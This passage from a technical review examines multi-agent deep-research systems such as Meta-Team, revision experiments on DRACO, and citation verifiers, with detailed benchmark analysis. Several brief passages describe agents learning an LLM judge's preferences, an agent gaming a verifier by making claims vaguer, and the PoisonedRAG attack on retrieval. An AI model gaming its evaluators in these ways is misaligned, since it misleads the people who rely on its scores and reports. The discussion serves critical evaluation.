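*EvoTeam* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a competing system, also reports a gain from Meta-Team. On six of the nine rows, Meta-Team averaged 58.30, against 52.08 for an unevolved team and 47.10 for a single agent. More than half of the gain over the unevolved team came from LOCA-Bench, where the score rose from 49.17 to 69.58. On GAIA it rose only from 72 to 73. When Meta-Team learned from a mixture of benchmarks instead of one at a time, its average fell to 55.55. The six rows did not include ResearchRubrics, the only benchmark on which the team starts with a single agent.

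### A head start of 5.6 points

The "unevolved team" on ResearchRubrics is the lead researcher working alone. The row therefore lists scores for two single agents, which differ by 5.6 points, followed by a score for a team.

The lower-scoring scaffold, at 43.9, follows a published recipe from AggAgent, a system that merges several independent attempts at a question. The scaffold searches and visits pages in a loop, under a prompt with requirements for citations, structure and stating confidence. The lead researcher, which can also read and write files, scored 49.5 with the same model. Hao and colleagues did not investigate which difference between the two scaffolds explains the gap. The recipe's lower score is slightly surprising, since its prompt covers much of what the rubrics reward.

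Anyone who compares Meta-Team with the single-agent baseline gets an improvement of 11.9 points, but nearly half of that existed before the first reflection.

AOrchestra, another system in the comparison, scored 51.5. Its lead agent creates up to four temporary helpers for a task and learns nothing from one task to the next. This suggests that delegation can add about 2 points over the lead researcher without any evolution, though the two scaffolds differ in other ways too. Four rival methods learned from the same 20 questions as Meta-Team. MASFly reached 50.8, but the other three scored between 40.3 and 45.9, below the lead researcher that had learned nothing, so feedback on 20 reports doesn't guarantee an improvement.

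### Three more evolution runs

The significance test for ResearchRubrics covers one finished team. It shows that this team very probably writes higher-scoring reports than the lead researcher did. Because the model decides what to change, another run of the same procedure could have produced a worse team.

Hao and colleagues checked this by evolving three teams from scratch. The teams averaged 53.7 (standard deviation 1.5), compared with 49.3 (standard deviation 2.1) for three tests of the unevolved lead researcher and 50.1 for MASFly. The expected gain from running Meta-Team on this benchmark is therefore closer to 4.4 points than to 6.3. The team in the main results seems to have been a lucky one. It scored 55.8, which is about as high as any of the three new teams can have scored, given their average and standard deviation.

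Repeating the test moved the unevolved lead researcher's score by 2.1 points, even though the lead researcher never changes and each score already averages three attempts at all 81 questions. Hwang and colleagues also found that re-running an identical team changed the outcome on about a third of their validation problems.

### Removing one kind of change at a time

The closest thing to a test of added specialists is an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see how much worse it does. Hao and colleagues evolved the lead researcher repeatedly, disabling one of the three levels of review each time.

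| Version | ResearchRubrics score | Compared with the unevolved lead researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Unevolved lead researcher | 49.5 | |
| Without agent-level changes | 47.9 | −1.6 |
| Without team-level changes | 52.1 | +2.6 |
| Without interaction-level changes | 54.4 | +4.9 |
| All three levels | 55.8 | +6.3 |

Disabling team-level changes lowered the score by 3.7 points, but that drop may not come entirely from losing specialists, because the team-level review can also rewrite the constitution. In the GAIA example about reading speeds, the Planner responded to a failure by adding a rule and did not change the roster. For a lead researcher with no teammates, a rule in the constitution is just another instruction, so team-level changes could raise its score even if it never recruited anyone.

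The 3.7 points also include any contribution from the interaction level. Only the team-level review adds roles, so without it the lead researcher works alone and has no exchanges to review. The version that scored 52.1 is in effect a single agent that edits its own instructions and skills. It gained 2.6 points, about two fifths of the full gain, without any specialists.

The three losses also can't be treated as shares of the total gain. Removing the agent level lowered the score by 7.9 points, the team level by 3.7 and the interaction level by 1.4. These add up to 13.0 points, more than twice the 6.3 points gained by the whole process, so either the levels must depend on one another or some of the differences are noise.

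In Meta-Team, a new specialist starts with a job description that the lead researcher agent wrote before seeing it work, and later agent-level reviews correct that description. Without those reviews, a citation verifier with a badly written prompt keeps that prompt and can change only through the other levels. That would help explain why the version with new roles, new rules and notes on teammates, but no agent-level changes, scored 47.9, below the lead researcher working alone. On Ansible, where the team starts with a planner, a developer and a reviewer, the version without agent-level changes still scored 48.5, well above the unevolved team's 40.8. Agent-level learning seems to matter less when adjusting an existing team than when building one from nothing, although the two benchmarks are very different.

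Each ablated version appears to come from a single evolution run, so some of the differences may be noise. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1. The 7.9-point difference for the agent level is more than three standard deviations, the 3.7-point difference for the team level is less than two, and the 1.4-point difference for the interaction level is less than one.

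Using the full system's three-run average of 53.7 instead of the lucky 55.8 shrinks the loss from removing team-level changes to 1.6 points and puts the version without interaction-level changes 0.7 points ahead of the full system. Removing agent-level changes still lowers the score by 5.8 points. The ablation therefore gives good evidence that agents should revise their own instructions, but only weak evidence that changing the team helps further.

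The advantage of having agents exchange observations is similarly uncertain on this benchmark. When Hao and colleagues gave the whole record to a single analyser instead, the resulting system scored 52.9, less than a point below Meta-Team's three-run average. The corresponding gap on Ansible was 3.3 points.

### The missing roster

Hao and colleagues don't report the final roster for ResearchRubrics or how many agents it contains, so it's unclear which specialists the lead researcher added. They also give no scores by axis. Their results therefore don't show that a citation verifier raised citation scores, or even that the team had one.

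The public code doesn't settle the matter because the README, by zz-haooo, lists no finished team for ResearchRubrics. It lists six base pools, which are the starting teams, and gives the commands for evolving and saving a team. Anyone with a model account could run those commands for about $44 at Hao and colleagues' prices, including $25 for the reviews, but this would produce a new roster rather than the one behind the published score.

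The costs are weak evidence about how much the team relied on added specialists. Excluding reviews, attempting the 20 evolution questions cost $19, or about 95 cents each, while the finished team spent about 91 cents per report on the held-out questions. The evolution run began with a lone researcher, so if the team had then added several agents that worked hard on every report, its final cost per report would probably have been noticeably higher than the evolution average. Perhaps the team stayed small, or the lead researcher seldom called on its specialists. The team may also have recruited them on the first question or two, or the agents may have learned to work more cheaply.

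Better citations alone can't plausibly account for a gain of 4 to 6 points, because only 3.5% of the rubric criteria concern references. If these criteria carry about the same weight as the others, raising the references score by 30 points would add about 1 point to the overall score, and raising it from 0 to 100 would add about 3.5. By comparison, a 10-point improvement on implicit requirements would add nearly 4. A citation verifier might still help on other axes, for example by catching a factual error while checking a source.

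### Two extra workers on LOCA-Bench

The clearest published example of Meta-Team adding agents is on LOCA-Bench. Each task in this benchmark comes in several sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens of material, but the job is the same at every size. The team started with a chairman and three workers, and had added two more workers after learning from 16 tasks at the 96,000-token size.

Hao and colleagues then measured the effect of team size by comparing the evolved team of six with a version restricted to the chairman and one worker, using tasks of six sizes. The full team's pass rate was 3.6 points higher, and it cost about 30% more to run.

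This shows a benefit from having more agents, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the two that Meta-Team added. The restricted team lacks four workers, the two that Meta-Team added and two that people had chosen. The right comparison would have been between the evolved team of six and the same team without the two added agents. The test may also exaggerate the value of the missing workers, because the chairman's instructions had evolved for a larger team.

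The figures suggest that much of the improvement came from something other than the added specialists. Subtracting 3.6 points from the evolved team's 87.9 gives about 84.3 for the chairman and one worker, compared with 82.1 for the unevolved team of four. If the two experiments are comparable, two agents with evolved instructions outperformed four without them and kept more than a third of the evolved team's 5.8-point gain.

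The new members also seem to differ from the specialists in the ResearchRubrics examples. Hao and colleagues call them additional workers, which suggests they were added to share a long job rather than to fill a narrow role created in response to a weak score. They credit these workers with keeping the team effective at 256,000 tokens. That is plausible, since each worker has less to read, but they report the team-size comparison only as an average over all six input lengths. At 8,000 tokens, Meta-Team was not the best of the three systems they compared.

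### One judge for learning and testing

The 55.8 on ResearchRubrics is also hard to interpret, because the same model very probably supplied both the feedback the team learned from and its test scores. Claude Opus 4.6 graded all the submissions, Hao and colleagues name no other judge for the evolution stage, and the code has a single folder for rubric grading.

Keeping 81 questions out of the evolution set prevents the team from memorising their rubrics. It doesn't prevent the team from learning what Opus 4.6 likes. If the judge is generous to longer reports, for example, the agents could discover this from 20 graded reports and profit from it on the other 81. The unevolved lead researcher would get no such benefit, so the gain could overstate any improvement that a human reader would notice. (Deliberate gaming of a judge is a more serious version of the problem, which a later section covers.)

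There are reasons not to discount the result too heavily. MASFly and the other learning methods had the same questions, and presumably the same judge, yet gained little or lost ground. If the judge's preferences were easy to learn, those methods would probably have improved more too. A general preference for text written by Claude models can't explain the main gain, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reports both before and after evolution. The GPT-5.5 experiment provides some further evidence against that explanation, but it doesn't use separate judges for learning and testing.

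Regrading the saved reports with a second judge would take little effort, and it would show how much of the gain remains with a judge that the team had never learned from. The developers of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, recommend Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison with the results that Sharma and colleagues published with the benchmark. Using that model would also make Meta-Team's scores more comparable with those of commercial research tools. Until someone does this, its 55.8 is not directly comparable with theirs.

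### An experiment that would isolate specialists

To find out what a specialist contributes, one would have to let the lead researcher make every other kind of change and vary only whether it can create an agent. Four versions would separate the main possibilities:

| Version | What the review can change |
|---|---|
| Alone | The lead researcher's own instructions and skills |
| Rules | The same, plus rules in the constitution |
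| Checklist | The same as "Rules", but any job description for a specialist becomes a skill that the lead researcher must carry out itself |
| Specialist | The same as "Rules", but the job description creates a separate agent |

The checklist version should get the same allowance of steps and tokens that the specialist would have had. If it did as well as the specialist version, the benefit would come from the extra instructions and work, and a separate agent would be unnecessary. If the specialist version did better, the fresh context would be the likely reason. Hao and colleagues' ablation compares something like "Alone" with the full system, but not the two versions in between.

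Such an experiment should publish every roster and report scores by axis, so that readers can check whether a citation verifier improved the references score before crediting it with a gain in the total. The evidence on references would still be weak, because the 81 held-out questions have only about 72 criteria on that axis, and one changed verdict moves the axis score by more than a point.

A test comparing the checklist and specialist versions would also need several evolution runs of each. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, about nine runs per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Evolving a team costs $44 and testing it costs $221, so all 18 runs would cost a little under $4,800, plus the judge model's fees.

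## Can an agent find its own weak axis? A revision experiment

While Meta-Team's lead researcher evolves, a grader tells it what was wrong with each report. Without the grader, it would have to find its weak axis by reading its own work. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether research agents can do this. Each agent wrote a report and then revised it under two conditions, one with no outside diagnosis and one with guidance that a second model derived from the grades.

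Older research gave reasons to expect little from the first condition. Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* in 2023, and Tyen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models couldn't find reasoning errors but could correct them when told where they were. Sabharwal and colleagues take the two papers to mean that the bottleneck is detecting errors, not correcting them. But other work from 2023 found that models can improve an answer by repeatedly criticising it. All of these results came from much older models.

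### Fifty tasks from DRACO

The tasks came from the benchmark in *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its creators started with 1,000 difficult requests that people had made to Perplexity's research tool in late 2025, picking ones where the user seemed unhappy with the answer. A language model removed personal details and made vague requests more precise, and 100 tasks remained after later filtering. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the rubrics with a model's help. About 45% of the tasks went back for revision because Perplexity's own tool scored above 90% on them.

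The average task has 39.3 criteria on four axes:

| Axis | What it covers | Criteria per task |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Specific, verifiable facts | 20.5 |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | Coverage, synthesis and trade-offs | 8.6 |
| Presentation quality | Structure, terminology, readability and objective tone | 5.6 |
| Citation quality | Citing primary sources | 4.8 |

DRACO's normalised score works like a ResearchRubrics score under binary grading, except that it never falls below 0 and the penalties can be far larger. No positive weight exceeds 20, but a dangerous medical recommendation can subtract 500. The benchmark therefore also has an unweighted pass rate, which is the fraction of criteria that a report satisfies by meeting a positive criterion or avoiding a fault.

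Scores depend heavily on which model judges the reports. When Zhong and colleagues graded the same reports five times with Gemini 3 Pro, each system's average varied by less than half a point. But Perplexity's best system scored 70.5 with that judge, 50.4 with GPT-5.2 and 75.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ranking of systems was not quite stable across judges either, though Zhong and colleagues describe it as stable. OpenAI's o3 research tool beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points under Gemini 3 Pro but lost to it by 9.3 under Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sabharwal and colleagues used GPT-5.2, the strictest of the three judges, on a sample of 50 tasks, so their scores look low beside the benchmark's main results.

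### A research team that starts again each time

The experiment used LangChain Open Deep Research, an open-source agent with four stages. A planner writes a research brief, a supervisor divides it into subtasks, researchers search the web in parallel, and a reporter turns their findings into a cited report. Sabharwal and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two GPT models date from April 2025, so newer models may be better judges of their own work.

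To revise a report, the system repeats all four stages. It receives the original question, its previous report, the feedback and an instruction to keep whatever is still valid, but the reporter writes a completely new report. In the self-reflection condition, the feedback was the single sentence "Please reflect on your current report and revise it," and the system received no scores or rubric.

Two rates measure what changed between one report and the next:

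$$\text{Incorporation rate} = \frac{\text{criteria unsatisfied before and satisfied after}}{\text{criteria unsatisfied before}}$$

$$\text{Regression rate} = \frac{\text{criteria satisfied before and unsatisfied after}}{\text{criteria satisfied before}}$$

The 50 tasks have 1,998 criteria in total. GPT-4.1-mini's first reports satisfied 868 and missed 1,130. After self-reflection, its revised reports satisfied 174 of the missed criteria, an incorporation rate of 15.4%, but failed 112 that the first reports had satisfied, a regression rate of 12.9%. The net gain was 62 criteria.

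### Self-reflection against guided revision

| Model | First report | Self-reflection | First guided revision | Second guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.76 | 40.18 (+2.42) | 53.11 (+15.35) | 54.45 (+1.34) |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.77 | 44.86 (+0.09) | 56.19 (+11.42) | 51.22 (−4.97) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.20 | 56.66 (−0.54) | 65.35 (+8.15) | 69.36 (+4.01) |

The changes in the last column are relative to the first guided revision, and the other changes are relative to the first report.

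Self-reflection did almost nothing for the two stronger models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 199 criteria and lost 198, even though it visited 44% more web pages than the first time and wrote reports 42% longer. Some of this turnover would probably occur in any fresh attempt, since the system searches and writes from scratch. A third condition, in which the system answered the question again without seeing its first report, would have shown how much.

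With guidance, the models lost about as many criteria as before (between 126 and 166) but gained between 301 and 393. The guidance therefore helped them find what was missing but did little to stop them from losing criteria they already met.

The results by axis are more useful for a system that has to choose a specialist. Each cell below gives the change in normalised score after self-reflection, followed by the change after the first guided revision.

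| Axis | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | +2.73 / +13.51 | +0.46 / +10.65 | −2.30 / +8.04 |
| Breadth and depth | +2.41 / +29.96 | +1.92 / +22.85 | +7.38 / +16.28 |
| Presentation | −1.29 / +4.41 | −4.87 / −1.57 | −3.31 / −4.32 |
| Citation quality | +3.37 / +10.27 | +3.07 / +8.23 | −5.12 / +5.16 |

Factual accuracy was the lowest-scoring axis in all three models' first reports, and it accounts for over half of the criteria. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash reflected on its own work, it gained a net 28 criteria on breadth and depth of analysis across the 50 tasks but lost a net 18 on factual accuracy. If it had used the same judgement to choose a specialist, it might well have recruited an analyst instead of the fact-checker it needed.

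Presentation scores fell for all three models under self-reflection, while analysis scores rose. Under guidance, presentation fell for two of the models, while their analysis scores rose by 16 and 23 points. The guidance didn't mention presentation, so these falls may just be side effects of rewriting. They would still matter to a system that uses scores by axis, because fixing one weakness can create another. A lead agent that responds to each new low score could keep adding specialists to fix problems caused by the previous ones.

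The experiment tests diagnosis only indirectly, because the models were never asked to name their weakest axis. A failure of diagnosis is the most likely explanation, since the same models could fix many of the same gaps in the guided condition, once they knew about them.

### How Research Gap Inference makes a diagnosis

The guidance came from a method that Sabharwal and colleagues call Research Gap Inference. It uses a language model to work backwards from a report's grades to the faults in the research behind it. In outline:

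1. The model receives the question and the criteria that the report passed and failed on factual accuracy and on breadth and depth, with the judge's brief explanation of each failure. A label marks the cases where the report committed a fault, as opposed to leaving something out.
2. It also receives the citation results, but only as clues. A report that relied on poor sources may have got its facts wrong for that reason. It doesn't receive the presentation results, which reveal little about the research.
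3. It groups the criteria by topic and compares passes with failures in each group. If the report passes a general criterion on a topic and fails the detailed ones, the research was probably shallow. If it fails everything on the topic, the research probably missed the topic altogether.
4. It judges how serious the gaps are and writes a message about two or three themes. The message may say where to look and what kind of evidence to look for, but may not give the missing facts, name particular documents or repeat the rubric.

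One task was to review research on detecting deepfakes, including the relevant laws. GPT-4.1's first report scored 50. It covered the right topics but described detection methods and laws in general terms, so the guidance was to find specific systems and work from the text of the legislation. The next report scored 79. It named the relevant article of the EU AI Act and the date it takes effect, and quantified how much worse detectors perform outside the laboratory, but it dropped a statistic about harm to women that the first report had included.

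Another task was to analyze the cash flow and debt of CME Group, which runs financial exchanges. The first report scored 14 because it used annual figures from other websites when the question required quarterly ones. The guidance was to use the quarterly filings. The agent found some of the missing figures but declared a crucial one unavailable, which ruined every calculation that depended on it. It also got wrong a figure that had been right before, and the score fell to 10.1.

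GPT-4.1 wrote the guidance for all three models, including for itself. In that case the same model failed to improve its reports by reflecting on them and then gained 11 points from its own diagnosis once it could see which criteria had passed and failed. It seems to have lacked the grades more than the ability to interpret them. (It also had a much more detailed prompt for the diagnosis than the single sentence it received for self-reflection, and that may account for some of the difference.)

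These gains need some discounting because the guidance came from the rubric for the same task the model was about to retry, and the judge then scored the new attempt with that rubric. The guidance left out the missing facts, but telling the model to find the exact titles and identifiers of laws still reveals a good deal about a rubric that rewards them. A specialist has to help with questions whose rubrics nobody has seen, so a gain of 8 to 15 points is better evidence that agents can act on a diagnosis than of how much a specialist would add.

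### Losses in later revisions

A second round of guidance helped much less. GPT-4.1 gained 219 criteria and lost 281, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 197 and lost only 123. The main difference was that DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept more of its previous report. It reused 54% of the links and 27% of the five-word sequences, while GPT-4.1 reused 27% of the links and under 2% of the sequences. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also using more than four million input tokens per report by this stage, about four times as many as GPT-4.1.

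Sabharwal and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1's second guided revision mostly helped reports with low scores. The reports that improved had averaged 44.7 beforehand, compared with 66.2 for those that got worse. They suggest that a good report has less to gain and more to lose from a rewrite. That is plausible, but chance would produce some of the same pattern, because reports that score well partly through luck tend to score lower the next time, whatever the feedback.

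A larger revision experiment found similar losses. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five research agents the same one-sentence request for self-reflection on three benchmarks, including ResearchRubrics. LangChain's agent, running mostly on GPT-4.1-mini, improved its coverage of the rubrics by 3 to 4 points, similar to that model's gain on DRACO. The other four barely changed or got worse. Four of the five agents cite sources. For each of them, on every benchmark, the cited pages supported a smaller fraction of the cited claims after revision, with drops of 2.4 to 67.4 points.

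This last result looks worse than the citation scores on DRACO, which rose slightly for the GPT models under self-reflection, but the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues retrieved the cited pages and checked each claim against them, whereas the DRACO rubrics mostly reward citing the right kind of source. A lead agent's citation score could therefore improve while more of its links failed to support its claims.

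Chen and colleagues also told the agents about one specific omission. The agents fixed it over 90% of the time but damaged 24% to 39% of the content that had already satisfied the rubric, and overall coverage fell in 13 of 15 cases. LangChain's agent lost 5 to 12 points this way, while almost the same scaffold and model gained 15 points on DRACO from the broader guidance. The benchmarks and scoring differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, if every revision rewrites the whole report, the feedback has to lead to enough fixes to make up for what the rewriting loses.

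This is a problem for any specialist that reads a finished draft and sends back a list of faults. A citation verifier might find three bad links, and the lead agent might remove them but lose six good parts of the draft in the rewrite. Chen and colleagues tried having a separate agent make the revisions, but the problem persisted. A lead agent that edits only the faulty sentences should be safer.

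### Choosing a specialist from a diagnosis

Neither study lets a team change its members. Sabharwal and colleagues kept the same four-stage system throughout and revised one report at a time, so they didn't test whether a diagnosis leads to a good choice of specialist. Their method does suggest how a lead agent could choose more carefully than by picking the axis with the lowest score. The same low score can come from several different faults:

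| Pattern in the grades | Likely fault | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| General criteria pass and detailed ones fail | Shallow research | An instruction to use primary documents, or a specialist that finds them |
| Whole parts of the question are missing | Poor planning | A requirement tracker |
| The facts are right but the sources are missing or wrong | Careless citing | A citation verifier |
| Criteria pass in one draft and fail in the next | Rewriting | Edits to the existing text, with a comparison of the two drafts |
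| The agent looks in the right place and can't get the evidence | Lack of access | A new search tool or data source |

These pairings are untested suggestions. The CME report shows why the last row matters. Another agent with the same search tools would probably have missed the same filing.

A diagnosis of one report is also too narrow to justify a permanent role. The lead agent would need to save the diagnoses from several tasks and look for faults that recur. The deepfake and CME reports have different subjects and very different scores, but both relied on summaries when they needed primary documents. If many reports had the same fault, a specialist in finding primary documents would be a reasonable addition. On DRACO, it might also improve low citation scores more than a verifier would. Those scores rose by 5 to 10 points under guidance that was not aimed directly at citations, and Sabharwal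 and colleagues think this happened because the agents consulted more suitable sources while filling other gaps.

When the lead agent compares axes, it should look at the number of criteria gained and lost as well as the percentages. In its first guided revision, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 163 factual accuracy criteria and lost 87, but gained 23 presentation criteria and lost 33, even though the incorporation rates were almost the same (33% for factual accuracy and 34% for presentation).

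### Eighteen citation criteria

Even a recurring fault can be due to chance, especially on an axis with few criteria. Based on the averages Sharma and colleagues report, 20 ResearchRubrics questions have about 513 criteria, of which only about 18 concern references.

Suppose that each criterion is an independent pass or fail and that all of them have equal weight. If the agent's true pass rate is *p* and there are *n* criteria, the 95% margin of error is

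$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* at 50%, where the margin is widest, the six axes come out as follows:

| Axis | Criteria in 20 questions | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit requirements | 202 | ±7 |
| Explicit requirements | 142 | ±8 |
| Synthesis | 81 | ±11 |
| Communication | 40 | ±15 |
| Instruction following | 30 | ±18 |
| Use of references | 18 | ±23 |

An agent that passes 9 of its 18 criteria on references could have a true pass rate from about 27% to 73%, so it might be very poor at references or better at them than at anything else.

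The real margin is wider because verdicts on the same report tend to agree. A report with no citations will probably fail every criterion on references, so the second failure adds little information. The usual correction divides the number of criteria by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of criteria per report and *r* measures how similar the verdicts within a report are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 18 criteria belong to nine reports with two each, they are equivalent to 12 independent criteria when *r* is 0.5, which widens the margin to ±28 points, and to nine when *r* is 1, which widens it to ±33.

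DRACO does better, with about 96 citation criteria in 20 tasks, but by less than that number suggests, because the almost five criteria for each report may tend to pass or fail together. The margin would be ±10 points if the criteria were independent, and ±17 if *r* were 0.5 again.

Chance alone can produce a "persistent weakness". Suppose a lead researcher passes 65% of criteria on every axis, so it has no special weakness in citations, and it may add a citation verifier once it has failed at least half of ten or more criteria on references. After exactly ten criteria, it will meet that condition by luck about 25% of the time. If it checks again after every further verdict up to the eighteenth, the chance rises to about 31%. These figures are for one axis, and the other small axes can raise false alarms too.

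A stricter threshold would prevent most of these mistakes but would also miss real weaknesses. If the lead researcher had to fail at least 12 of the 18, an agent with no special weakness would meet the condition less than 1% of the time. But an agent that typically fails 60% of its citation criteria would meet it only 37% of the time.

A better rule is to wait for a second set of questions. The lead researcher would check its record once, after the first 20 questions, and suspect a weakness if it had failed at least half of the citation criteria. It would add a verifier only if it also failed at least half of the citation criteria in 20 new questions. If the criteria were independent, this rule would wrongly add a verifier about 2% of the time and would catch the agent with the 60% failure rate about 75% of the time. If the two criteria in each report always passed or failed together, the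 figures would be 3% and 54%.

At Meta-Team's prices, 20 more questions would cost about $19 plus the judge's fees. The questions need to be new, because retrying the old ones would test the same few criteria again. It would also help to choose questions that have citation criteria. Twenty reports with two criteria each would give a margin of ±19 points when *r* is 0.5, compared with ±28 for the nine reports in the example.

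## What citation verifiers and requirement trackers do, and how well they work

A citation verifier that can't tell good citations from bad ones may not help a lead agent, even if the agent has correctly identified its citations as weak. A citation can be bad because its link is broken, because the page doesn't support the claim, or because the page supports the claim but is itself wrong.

### How often citations fail

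The easiest failure to measure is a link that doesn't work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents had cited in answers to 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses failed to load. Rao and colleagues then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By that measure, the systems had invented 3% to 13% of their addresses. (The paper calls these figures lower bounds, but a real page that vanished before the archive copied it would also count as invented, which pushes the figures up.)

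A working link proves little about the claim next to it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, fetched the pages that 14 models had cited in research reports. For each cited sentence, a judge model decided whether the page was on the same topic, and then whether it supported the specific facts, numbers and dates. Five of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
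|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Meta-Team's agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the system's lead researcher may well have a real citation problem to solve. The problem is easy to miss because the lead researcher's links nearly always lead to a page on the right subject.

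The last column probably overstates the failures somewhat. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover. The judge also had to mark unclear cases as unsupported. Newer models may also do better.

The same study found that cited pages supported a smaller share of claims as agents searched more. With a limit of 2 tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims, compared with 46% at 10 calls and 17% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, although longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. If overload is the cause, that strengthens the case for a separate verifier with a fresh context.

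Much less is known about whether the supporting pages are reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. It cites an attack called PoisonedRAG, in which a handful of planted passages changed a system's answers about 90% of the time. A verifier that only compared claims with passages would approve those answers, because the planted passages do support them.

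### From a claim to a correction

Unlike Anthropic's CitationAgent, which places citations, a citation verifier tests the ones that are already there. This takes six steps:

1. **Extract a claim.** The verifier splits the draft into claims and pairs each with its link. "The dam cost $2 billion and opened in 1994" contains two claims, and the source may support only one. Onweller and colleagues used an ordinary program to pair sentences with links, so this step needn't use a model.
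2. **Open the source.** A program can test whether a link works, but paywalls and blocks on automated visitors make some results unclear. In one of Rao and colleagues' experiments, 10% to 20% of addresses fell into this group. A check of 600 of them with a real browser found that 89% were live or merely blocked, so a verifier shouldn't delete a citation just because it can't open the page.
3. **Find the passage.** The evidence may be in a table near the end of a long document. A verifier that reads only the opening will wrongly report that the support is missing.
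4. **Decide whether the passage supports the claim.** Models still make many mistakes here. Ding and colleagues report that even judges trained for this decision level off at an F1 of about 80% on a benchmark called AttributionBench.
5. **Judge the source.** The verifier asks who published the page, how old it is and whether better sources disagree.
6. **Return a correction.** The lead agent needs to know which claim failed and why, and preferably what would fix it: a different source, a weaker claim or a deletion.

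A bad citation in a team's final draft may originate several steps earlier. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares each agent's output with the material that agent received, and distinguishes four errors. An agent may make a claim that no source supports, rely on a claim that arrived without a citation, leave its own claim uncited, or give citations that cover only part of what it used. If a researcher passes on an uncited figure and the lead agent repeats it, a verifier that sees only the draft can flag the figure but can't tell where it came from. Giving the verifier the researchers' notes would help it trace the figure, but would also make its context less fresh.

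Checking links, the most mechanical part of the job, already works well. Rao and colleagues wrote a tool called `urlhealth`, just 83 lines of Python, that tests an address and looks for it in the archive. They gave it to three models answering 435 expert-written questions and let the models correct their own citations. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The paper also puts invented addresses at 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final citations, which is hard to square with the 0.6%.)

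Part of that improvement may come from citing less. GPT-5.1 gave 11.1 addresses per question with the tool, compared with 46.4 in the researchers' main experiment, although the two setups differ. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. So a verifier helps only if the lead agent can act on its output.

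A citation verifier also cannot check a claim that has no citation. In Chen and colleagues' revision experiment, 68% of the reports that Perplexity's Sonar research agent produced after self-reflection contained no citations. A verifier that counted only bad citations would pass all of these reports. Ding and colleagues describe a related problem with fact-checking scores, which ignore claims that a report omits or states too vaguely to check. A lead agent could therefore satisfy a strict verifier by making the report worse, for example by replacing "sales fell 12% in 2024" with "sales have declined".

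### DeepFact-Eval: checking claims one at a time

DeepFact-Eval, which Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, published in March 2026, is a more ambitious verifier. It tests each claim against the wider scientific literature instead of only the cited page. This lets it check uncited claims, and it can catch a claim whose source is outdated, disputed or selectively chosen. It works as follows:

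1. It reads the whole report to establish what the claim means in context.
2. It writes several search queries to find relevant documents.
3. It retrieves the documents and summarises each one.
4. It asks follow-up questions of each document, to recover details that the summaries left out.
5. It either searches again, if the evidence is thin and some budget remains, or gives a verdict with its reasons.

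Huang and colleagues tested it on 621 claims from 15 research reports. The systems in this table all used GPT-4.1:

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE (searches the web and reads snippets) | 55.9% | negligible |
| FIRE (searches repeatedly until confident) | 58.5% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher (a general research agent) | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | $1.16 |
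| DeepFact-Eval, five related claims at a time | 77.9% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |

According to Huang and colleagues' description of the test set, about 59% of its claims were supported, so a checker that answered "supported" every time would have matched FIRE and beaten SAFE. The older tools tended to reject a claim whenever they couldn't find a matching snippet, but claims in research reports often depend on evidence spread over a whole document. GPT-Researcher recognised 99% of the supported claims but also approved many unsupported ones, because it accepted documents that were only roughly on the topic.

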